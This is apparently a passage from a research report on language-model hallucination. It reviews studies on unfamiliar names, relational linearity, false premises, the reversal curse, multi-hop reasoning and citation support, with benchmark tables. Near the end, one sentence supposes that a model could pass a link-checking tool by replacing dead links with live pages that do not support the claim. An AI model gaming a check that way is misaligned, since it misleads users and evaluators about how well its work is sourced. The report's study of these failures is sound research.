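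The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it answered that it did not know. In the Karpathy case, the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The Karpathy answer is a wrong-entity error, since only the authorship is false.

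This is a single example, and the features cannot be the whole mechanism. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the other interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared name recognition with factual accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, a probe trained on the model's activations ranked a famous name above an invented one at least 99% of the time. Yet the models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes.

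An athlete counted as correct only if all five of the model's one-sentence answers were right, and some failed because an answer was cut short. More lenient marking gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Larger models had learned more facts, but recognition was already close to perfect in the smallest model.

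The models also made almost no use of their internal signal for unfamiliar names. Across 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. The signal therefore does not produce refusals by itself, and a model probably has to learn in training to refuse in response to it. Even that would not protect against false statements about familiar names.

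### Why some relations invite an answer

A model might refuse one question about an unknown name but answer another, and familiarity with the name does not explain the difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose that it depends on the relation being asked about, in particular on whether one simple rule leads from the subject to the answer.

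A model represents each name as a vector. Let **s** be the vector for a landmark and **o** the vector for its country. An affine map multiplies **s** by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector **b**:

**ô** = W**s** + **b**

The result, **ô**, is a prediction of the country's vector. W and **b** are the same for every landmark, so the map captures what landmarks in general have to do with their countries and does not look up each case. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate map for each relation on three quarters of a set of real pairs, then tested it on the rest. They scored each relation by the cosine improvement:

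Δcos = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

As with CLIP, a higher cosine means a closer match. The first term measures how close the prediction is to the true answer, and the second how close the subject was before the map was applied. If the cosines for one landmark are 0.9 and 0.1, it contributes 0.8 to the average. A high score means that one rule works well for the whole relation, which Lu and colleagues call linear. (The rule runs only from landmark to country, and whether a model can reverse a relation is a separate question.)

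"Which country is this landmark in?" scores 0.94, while "who is the CEO of this company?" scores 0.62. This is probably because landmarks in the same country often have similar names and appear in similar texts, so a rule learned from some of them helps with others. Knowing who runs some companies is almost no help in working out who runs another.

Lu and colleagues suggest that linear relations are risky when the subject is unknown. The general rule still produces a plausible country for a landmark that does not exist, and the model can give that country as its answer. No such rule produces a name for a company that does not exist, so refusing should be easier.

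### Three thousand questions about nothing

To test this, Lu and colleagues built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions covering 15 relations, with 200 made-up subjects for each. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five questions as possibly about something real. The right response is always to refuse, and any specific answer, even a hedged one, counts as an invention. In the main test, the researchers told the models to answer with a single short phrase. They also ran versions where they gave no such instruction, or told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know.

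| | Correlation between linearity and invention | Invented answers: short phrase | no instruction | told to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

On the short-phrase test, all four models invented answers more often for more linear relations. Linearity accounts for about 34% to 70% of the variation between relations (0.58² ≈ 0.34 and 0.84² ≈ 0.70). The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. These larger models still invented answers to most of the questions (64% and 68%).

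Without the short-phrase instruction, the correlation remained between 0.66 and 0.80 in three of the models, while Llama invented too few facts to measure a correlation. Telling the models to admit ignorance removed nearly all the inventions, so they could refuse when told to. Linearity seems to matter most when a model is under some pressure to answer.

The kind of invention also varies. When asked which country the non-existent Tedoso Hall is in, a model named a real country, "United States". When asked for the CEO of the non-existent Dalete Systems, a model made up a person, "Golan Vekstein". Both answers are inventions, so a less linear relation does not guarantee a refusal.

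Questions about real subjects show the same difference. Lu and colleagues found that 81% of 13,960 answers that did not match the reference answer were still plausible for the relation, meaning they named a real thing of the right kind. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. For example, one answer wrongly named Nike as the developer of a camera part, while another said the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was Salomon Menuhin, who does not seem to have existed. How often written answers name the wrong real entity rather than an invented one may therefore depend partly on which relations people ask about.

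### Better when known, worse when unknown

All four models were more accurate about real subjects on the more linear relations. The relations that a model represents most simply are therefore the ones it answers most accurately for real subjects, but also the ones for which it most readily invents facts about unreal subjects.

This makes it hard to treat "relations" as one class. A benchmark about which countries landmarks are in could make a model look reliable if the landmarks are famous and unreliable if they are obscure. A benchmark about company heads could give different results from the landmark one, whether its subjects are famous or obscure. Some of Lu and colleagues' 15 relations, such as a person's occupation or the instrument they play, are also close to what image researchers would call attributes.

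The accuracy result calls for some caution because it excludes refusals and does not separate knowledge from lucky guesses. A model will often guess a landmark's continent correctly because there are only a few options, but it will almost never guess the name of a CEO.

The main result has the same problem, because relations with few common answers may be easier both to fit with a simple map and to guess. Lu and colleagues controlled for the range of possible answers in six ways, and linearity remained a significant predictor of invention in five. In the sixth, which used the effective number of answers (a count that gives rare answers less weight), the association was still positive but no longer significant (p = 0.09). Linearity may therefore partly reflect how easy an answer is to guess.

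Fifteen relations are also very few data points, and resampling them gave a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.95 for Gemma's correlation. Lu and colleagues measured linearity on real subjects and invention on made-up ones, and they did not test whether the map predicts the particular answer a model invents. They describe their result as a correlation and suggest testing the cause by changing the representations inside a model. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds in current ones.

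### Asking whether a thing exists, or assuming that it does

Every SyntHal question is worded as if its subject exists. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, compared such questions with direct questions about existence. They made more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text. On average, six widely used open models treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

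The gap is far larger in some models. These are the shares of answers, in per cent, that did not recognise a problem with an invented event, creative work or place:

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
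| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, nearly always denied that these things existed when asked directly, but gave a location for four out of five of them when the question assumed they existed. The model could detect a problem with the name but did not use that information when answering the location question. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little difference between the questions. Llama 3.1 8B had low rates throughout, partly because it also refused more questions about real things.

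An event's place counts as a relation in this comparison because it links the event to another entity, while a date is closer to an attribute. For invented names of this kind, every model that Jung and Gonen list supplied a place more often than a date. Many of the invented names contain a place, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", so a model can easily guess a location from the name but not a year. The result therefore doesn't show a general weakness with relations, but it fits the idea that models invent most readily when a plausible answer is easy to guess.

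Invention rates like these also depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B treated invented things as real in 9% of its answers on PhantomBench and 64% on a similar task in *HalluLens* (2025), and it invented answers to 87% of the short-phrase questions in SyntHal. Rates from different tests therefore cannot show how two models compare, let alone whether models accept invented entities more often than false relations.

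Models also differ in how often they invent answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions based on false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The model made up an answer to 69% of them, about 43 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model, and refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions. Jung and Gonen note that web search can help, because a search for an invented name often finds nothing. It would probably help less with a false link between two famous names, since a search for either name returns many results.

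### False links between real things

A question can also name only real things and still rest on a false claim. "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" is an example, because Einstein's prize was in physics. A signal for unfamiliar names would not flag such questions, so we might expect models to accept them more often than questions about things that do not exist.

The most direct comparison does not support this. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, to follow instructions and tested it on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in its three parts assume a relation that does not hold (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC), or replace nouns in ordinary questions with invented words (RefuNQ).

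After standard training, the model refused more of the false relations than of the inventions. Becker and colleagues also tried a method called Recall Rewrite, which removes claims from the training answers if the model could not consistently recall them beforehand. This reversed the order:

| | False relations (FalseQA) | Invented concepts (NEC) | Invented words (RefuNQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training: unanswerable questions refused | 57% | 44% | 51% |
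| Standard training: answerable questions refused | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Standard training: accuracy | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| Recall Rewrite: unanswerable questions refused | 64% | 66% | 79% |
| Recall Rewrite: answerable questions refused | 23% | 27% | 47% |
| Recall Rewrite: accuracy | 71% | 70% | 66% |

The reversal comes largely from a greater tendency to refuse all questions, as shown by the shares of answerable questions refused, which are calculated from Becker and colleagues' other figures. Accuracy here is the share of questions that the model rightly refused or rightly did not refuse. By that measure, the model did best on false relations under both methods, though only narrowly with Recall Rewrite.

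The false relations may simply have been easier to spot. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) criticise earlier questions of this kind as too obvious, such as one about how many eyes the sun has. A model can reject that question from general knowledge, much as a text-only model can reject a caption about grass eating a horse.

Their own 700 questions are much less obvious. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games, then recall that Iran's only freestyle gold that year came in the 74 kg class. The three wrestlers offered as answers are all real, and the fourth option, "I do not know", is correct.

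Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose it between 5% and 19% of the time. Picking at random would give 25%, so most of the models did no better than chance. When Shafiei and colleagues asked why a model had chosen "I do not know", no model scored above 26% at identifying a false premise as the reason.

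MultiHoax has no matching questions about invented people or events, so it cannot show that false relations are harder to notice than false names. Its questions are also harder because they require an extra reasoning step and have no option for marking the question itself as wrong. The models tested are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. But the results show that models can accept a false relation when it is plausible and every name in the question is real.

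Refusal is also not always the right response to a question that contains a false relation. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests answers based on a supplied text, includes a question about the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil". The text gives the population of New York, so a good answer could supply the figure and correct the mistake about Brazil. A question about the population of a city that does not exist has no such answer. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss some good answers to questions with false relations, and make models look worse at handling them than they are.

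## Can models reverse a relation or chain two together?

People can ask about a relation from either end and use the answer to one question to ask the next. They can do neither with a claim that something exists, so a model has two more ways to fail on relations.

Models have trouble with both. A standard language model trained on a fact in only one direction usually can't answer questions about it in the other direction. Models that know two facts separately often can't combine them if they have to answer immediately. Both failures are much less common when a model writes out its reasoning first, and one model from 2026 can chain four or five facts even without doing so.

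### Learning a fact in one direction

To make sure that no model had met their facts before, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name always first, 30 with the description always first, and 30 in both orders. Each fact came in many wordings. The facts in both orders were there to show the model that such statements can run either way. Berglund and colleagues then asked about the other 60 facts in new wordings. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest GPT-3:

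| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description, which is harder to match exactly than a name.)

These scores might miss a small amount of learning, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any run. More data and different training settings did not help, and Llama models failed in the same way.

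Real facts show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

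The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment with invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues did not know which orders appeared in GPT-4's training data, and a little-known parent's name may be a poor cue for the child's. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Such training cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models did not have it and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

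### What next-word prediction stores

A standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If the training text gives entity A, then a relation, then entity B, the part of the loss that concerns the fact is

−log P(B | A, relation)

When A comes before B in the training text, training lowers the loss by changing how the model processes A, so that B becomes a likely continuation. The loss does not reward the model for producing A after it has read B. *DiffER* (2026) describes the layers that hold facts as a one-way memory, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse.

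Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a single-layer model that stores who is married to whom in one matrix. Training on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in the part of the matrix that maps wives to husbands. The part that maps husbands to wives ends up the same for every wife, so given "Bob's wife is", the model gives all the wives the same score.

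The forward probabilities do contain the missing information in principle. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) ÷ Σ P(B | A′) × P(A′)

where the sum runs over every possible entity A′. To find the director of a film, a model could go through all the names it knows and pick the one that makes the film the most likely continuation. A model that answers immediately seems not to carry out this search.

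If the statement is in the prompt, the model can copy whichever entity answers the question. When Berglund and colleagues put each fact in the prompt, every size of GPT-3 reversed at least 96.7% of them, and most reversed all of them. The models can therefore infer that if Barrington directed a film, the film's director is Barrington. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled training and attributes reversal failures to word order.

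*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some reversals are invalid. "Messi is a footballer" does not make Messi the only answer to "Who is a footballer?", so a fair test has to use questions with a proper inverse.

### Ways around the reversal curse

The simplest remedy is to train on each fact in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports that this made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. But most facts are rare, so even trillions of words of ordinary text will state many of them in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using all the training text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, models trained this way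 did far better on reversed questions than standard models.

Other researchers change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested why filling in blanks helps. Their models saw many facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. Models trained on next-word prediction again scored near zero on the reversed test facts, so seeing other facts in both directions isn't enough. BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a blank, scored 86% on invented celebrities. Gemma 3, a next-word model that the researchers trained to restore a text from a copy with blanks, scored 45%. When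 the researchers never blanked out the first entity of a fact, both scores fell to 0%, so the model apparently has to practise producing that entity.

Even the successful models seem to store the two directions separately. In Gemma, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were about as different as those for two unrelated facts. A simple classifier could not distinguish these pairs from unrelated ones, although it would miss a more complicated connection. A model may therefore have to learn separately the two directions of what a person sees as a single relational fact.

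Ma and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse facts without training it on the reversed versions. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples and added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information about who married whom. The model then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the extra sentences. The method is fragile, since accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single vocabulary entries such as "34" but only 10% when they were three entries long. When the added sentences were simpler, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse direction, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

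### How much of the effect is left in current models

Frontier models still do worse on reversed questions, but the gap is far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each in both directions. A question is "direct" if its answer comes second in the Wikipedia text. For example, a direct question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with them.

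Calderon and colleagues compared direct and reverse questions about facts that a model could reproduce when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to them. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash showed some gap. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

These facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, which would explain why GPT-5 did so much better than the scores of zero in the experiment with invented celebrities. The direction of the question also matters less than how famous the subject is. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the facts it had stored from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but only 63% of those from the least visited fifth.

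On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any model and slightly easier for nine of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but cannot always recall it. Another possible explanation is that the options supply the missing name. A model that reads "Love and Money" among the options can recall who formed that band, which is the direction it learned, and check the answer against the question. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting a model propose a name and then test it.

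### Knowing two facts but not their combination

Answering "Who is married to the singer of 'Halo'?" requires two triples, (Halo, sung by, Beyoncé) and (Beyoncé, married to, Jay-Z). Researchers call each step a hop and the shared entity, here Beyoncé, the bridge. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed such questions even when they could answer both halves, and they named this the compositionality gap.

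Suppose we ask a model 100 two-step questions, and it can recall both facts needed for 80 of them. If it answers 48 of those 80 correctly, it fails on the other 32, so its gap is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) divides by all the questions instead, which would give 32%. Dividing by 80 is better for comparing models, because the figure based on all the questions also falls when a model can recall fewer facts.

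*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of 20 chains, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B both got all 40 single facts right. On the combined questions, Qwen got 12 of 20 right in one wording and 14 in another, while Gemma got 11 in both.

The first section of this report estimated how often a claim should fail just because it has several parts. By that estimate, there should be no errors here, because the models got each part right every time. The errors must come from combining the facts. Typically, the models gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

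### Facts learned separately

A right answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model took two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because that phrase often appears near her name. To prevent this, they excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

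Invented facts rule out such shortcuts more completely. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then tested them on two-step questions that required an immediate answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had learned before fine-tuning. Models can therefore chain facts without writing out the steps, but success seems to depend on how they learned each fact.

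*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar failure using a set of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group of them, some models answered 97% of questions about a single fact correctly, but mostly failed on questions like "What is the birthday of X's friend?", even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

As with reversal, putting the facts in the prompt removes most of the difficulty of chaining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of the possible facts for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem several times, the model chained two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time, without writing any reasoning.

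### Looking for the bridge inside the network

A language model passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. If early layers identify the singer of "Halo" as Beyoncé, later layers still have to retrieve whom she married. A model that stores this second fact mainly in its early layers has already passed the layers where it could retrieve that fact.

Earlier studies partly support this picture. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises them as showing that a model often retrieves the bridge correctly but its later layers do not use it. This would also explain why small models tend to answer with the bridge itself. However, the steps may not strictly follow the order of the layers, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) sets out to test. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also warns that most evidence on how silent chaining emerges during training comes from toy models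 and artificial tasks.

Greenblatt offers behavioural evidence that chaining is hard partly because the facts must be looked up in sequence. Models were better at adding the answers to several factual questions than at chaining the same number of steps. Addition needs just as many facts, but a model can look them up in parallel.

### With and without written reasoning

Greenblatt's main test asks questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must give the answer immediately, and always choosing the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also tried adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more positions at which to compute. These are the shares of correct answers:

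| | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, with filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions. No model was clearly above chance on the four-step questions.

Gemini's scores may be inflated because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but still estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. The scores also depend on which facts are tested. On better-known facts, Opus 4's two-step score with filler rose to 52%, while Gemini's fell to 53%.

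Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, so if errors are independent it should get about 99.4% of the two-step questions right (0.997 × 0.997). Without written reasoning it did worse than Opus 4, so it failed on more than two thirds of them. With reasoning it scored 96.8% across chains of two to four steps. Once the model has written down the bridge, the next step is an ordinary single-fact question, and nearly all of the compositionality gap disappears.

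Newer models need written reasoning less. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five steps without it, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping, which sends information through the same layers again, helps a lot with this kind of task. The account of the missing second lookup would predict this, because looping would give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers.

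### When a missing inference becomes a false claim

A model that cannot reverse or combine facts produces a falsehood only if it answers anyway. Calderon and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of answers were only partly right, evasive or impossible to check. Almost all the remaining failures were false answers. But they asked for only the answer, which discourages a model from responding "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could give that response in the celebrity test, so some of its failures may not have been false answers.

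The tests of chaining have the same limitation. Greenblatt's questions demand an immediate answer, so the scores measure what a model can work out at once, not how often it would give a false answer if it could reason first or abstain. A model writing freely can also start from either entity. It can write that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer without having to start from her name, and it can name the singer before the spouse. Reversal and chaining failures are therefore probably a smaller source of false relations in essays and biographies than in short answers.

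The names in a question may also affect whether a model that fails refuses to answer or says something false. As the previous section described, models are more likely to refuse when a name is unfamiliar, so we expect more refusals for a question that starts from Mary Lee Pfeiffer than for one that starts from Hamlet. Everything in the Hamlet question looks familiar, and a model that gets only as far as the bridge, Denmark, can confidently give it as a capital.

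## Do cited sources exist, and do they support the claim?

When a model cites a source for a sentence, it claims that the source exists and that the source supports the sentence. Researchers can therefore check an existence claim and a relational claim in the same citation.

Models with web search now mostly cite pages that exist, but those pages often do not support the claims they are cited for. In two studies that measured both problems on the same answers, every model had a higher rate of unsupported claims than of nonexistent sources. The size of the gap is much less certain, because "support" is vaguer than existence.

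In an example from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but SimpleQA was deliberately limited to questions whose answers do not change over time.

### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,300 web links in reports that ten commercial systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

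Rao and colleagues used software to request each web address. They counted an error or a failed connection as a dead link, unless the site had refused access, which usually means it blocks automated visitors. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If not, they concluded the model had probably made up the address.

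Depending on the system, 5% to 19% of links were dead and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented links (13.3%) and gave about 113 links per report. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%, so deep research agents are not always worse. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests the models wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

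Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete and a real page missing from it counts as invented. A link can also work even if the model gave the wrong title or authors.

It is harder to check whether a reference exists when it has no link. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), an automatic check left 36% to 61% of citations unresolved in nearly all the conditions tested. Of 35 unresolved citations then checked by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved.

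Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and had them answer 435 expert-written questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their detailed results are less favourable to GPT-5.1, with 0.6% of its links leading to pages that had disappeared and another 1.8% probably invented. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of blocking and paywalls. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

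The tool only tests whether a link works, so a model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim.

### Support in the same reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already measured support in reports from these systems. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each statement with its link, remove duplicates, and check whether the text of the linked page gave enough evidence for the statement. They call the share of statements that passed this check citation accuracy. Across 16 systems, it ranged from 39% for Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search.

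The next table compares the two sets of results, in per cent. They come from two different studies, although both used the stored DeepResearch Bench reports.

| | Links that probably never existed | Statements without support | Without support once the page exists (low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5 | 22.0 | 19 |
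| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 4.6 | 18.1 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 4.8 | 18.2 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1, search | 5.4 | 12.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, search | 7.4 | 15.4 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 8.7 | 15.0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, search | 8.8 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3 | 18.6 | 6 |

All ten systems have more unsupported statements than invented links. Invented links may account for some of the unsupported statements, since a page that does not exist cannot support anything. The last column shows the share of statements with real links that are unsupported, if every invented link led to an unsupported statement and all links carry the same number of statements. For OpenAI Deep Research, this share is (22.0 − 3.5) ÷ 96.5, or about 19%.

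On that assumption, only five of the systems clearly do worse on support than on existence. The two Claude models do about equally well on both, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research do better on support. These results do not show that support is generally harder to get right than existence.

### Measuring both at once

HalluHard gives clearer evidence because Fan and colleagues checked both parts of every citation. They asked models difficult questions in several fields, followed up twice, and required citations throughout. An automated judge then searched for each source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the source was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the claim. These are the failure rates on research questions, in per cent:

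| | Source wrong or missing | Content not supported | Not supported when the source is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 24 |

The last column is calculated from Fan and colleagues' figures. Without search, 75.3% of GPT-5.2's claims failed at least one of the two checks. This includes 28.1% with a bad source and 47.2% with a good source that didn't support the claim. Support was therefore missing for about 66% of the claims with a good source, far more than the 28.1% of all claims that had a bad one. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because half of the research questions came from papers with few citations.

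Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same order in all 14 models they tested on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Some of the results, in per cent, are:

| | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
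| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Most of the loss comes after the model has found a relevant page. But the way Onweller and colleagues count makes support look worse. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. They also count a fact as unsupported if their judge is uncertain.

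This probably explains why these models score so much lower than the older ones on DeepResearch Bench. It is unlikely that GPT-5.4 supports its statements only about half as often as GPT-4o did.

### Why web search helps more with existence

A model that copies an address from search results cites a page that exists, or did until recently. For the page to support the claim, the model also has to open it, find the relevant passage, claim no more than the passage does, and attach the citation to the right sentence.

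In HalluHard, search reduced source failures by 77% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Opus 4.5, but reduced support failures by only 30% and 65%. In percentage points, Opus's support failures fell more than its source failures (54 against 32) because they were more common without search. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, which made it hard to check details in research papers.

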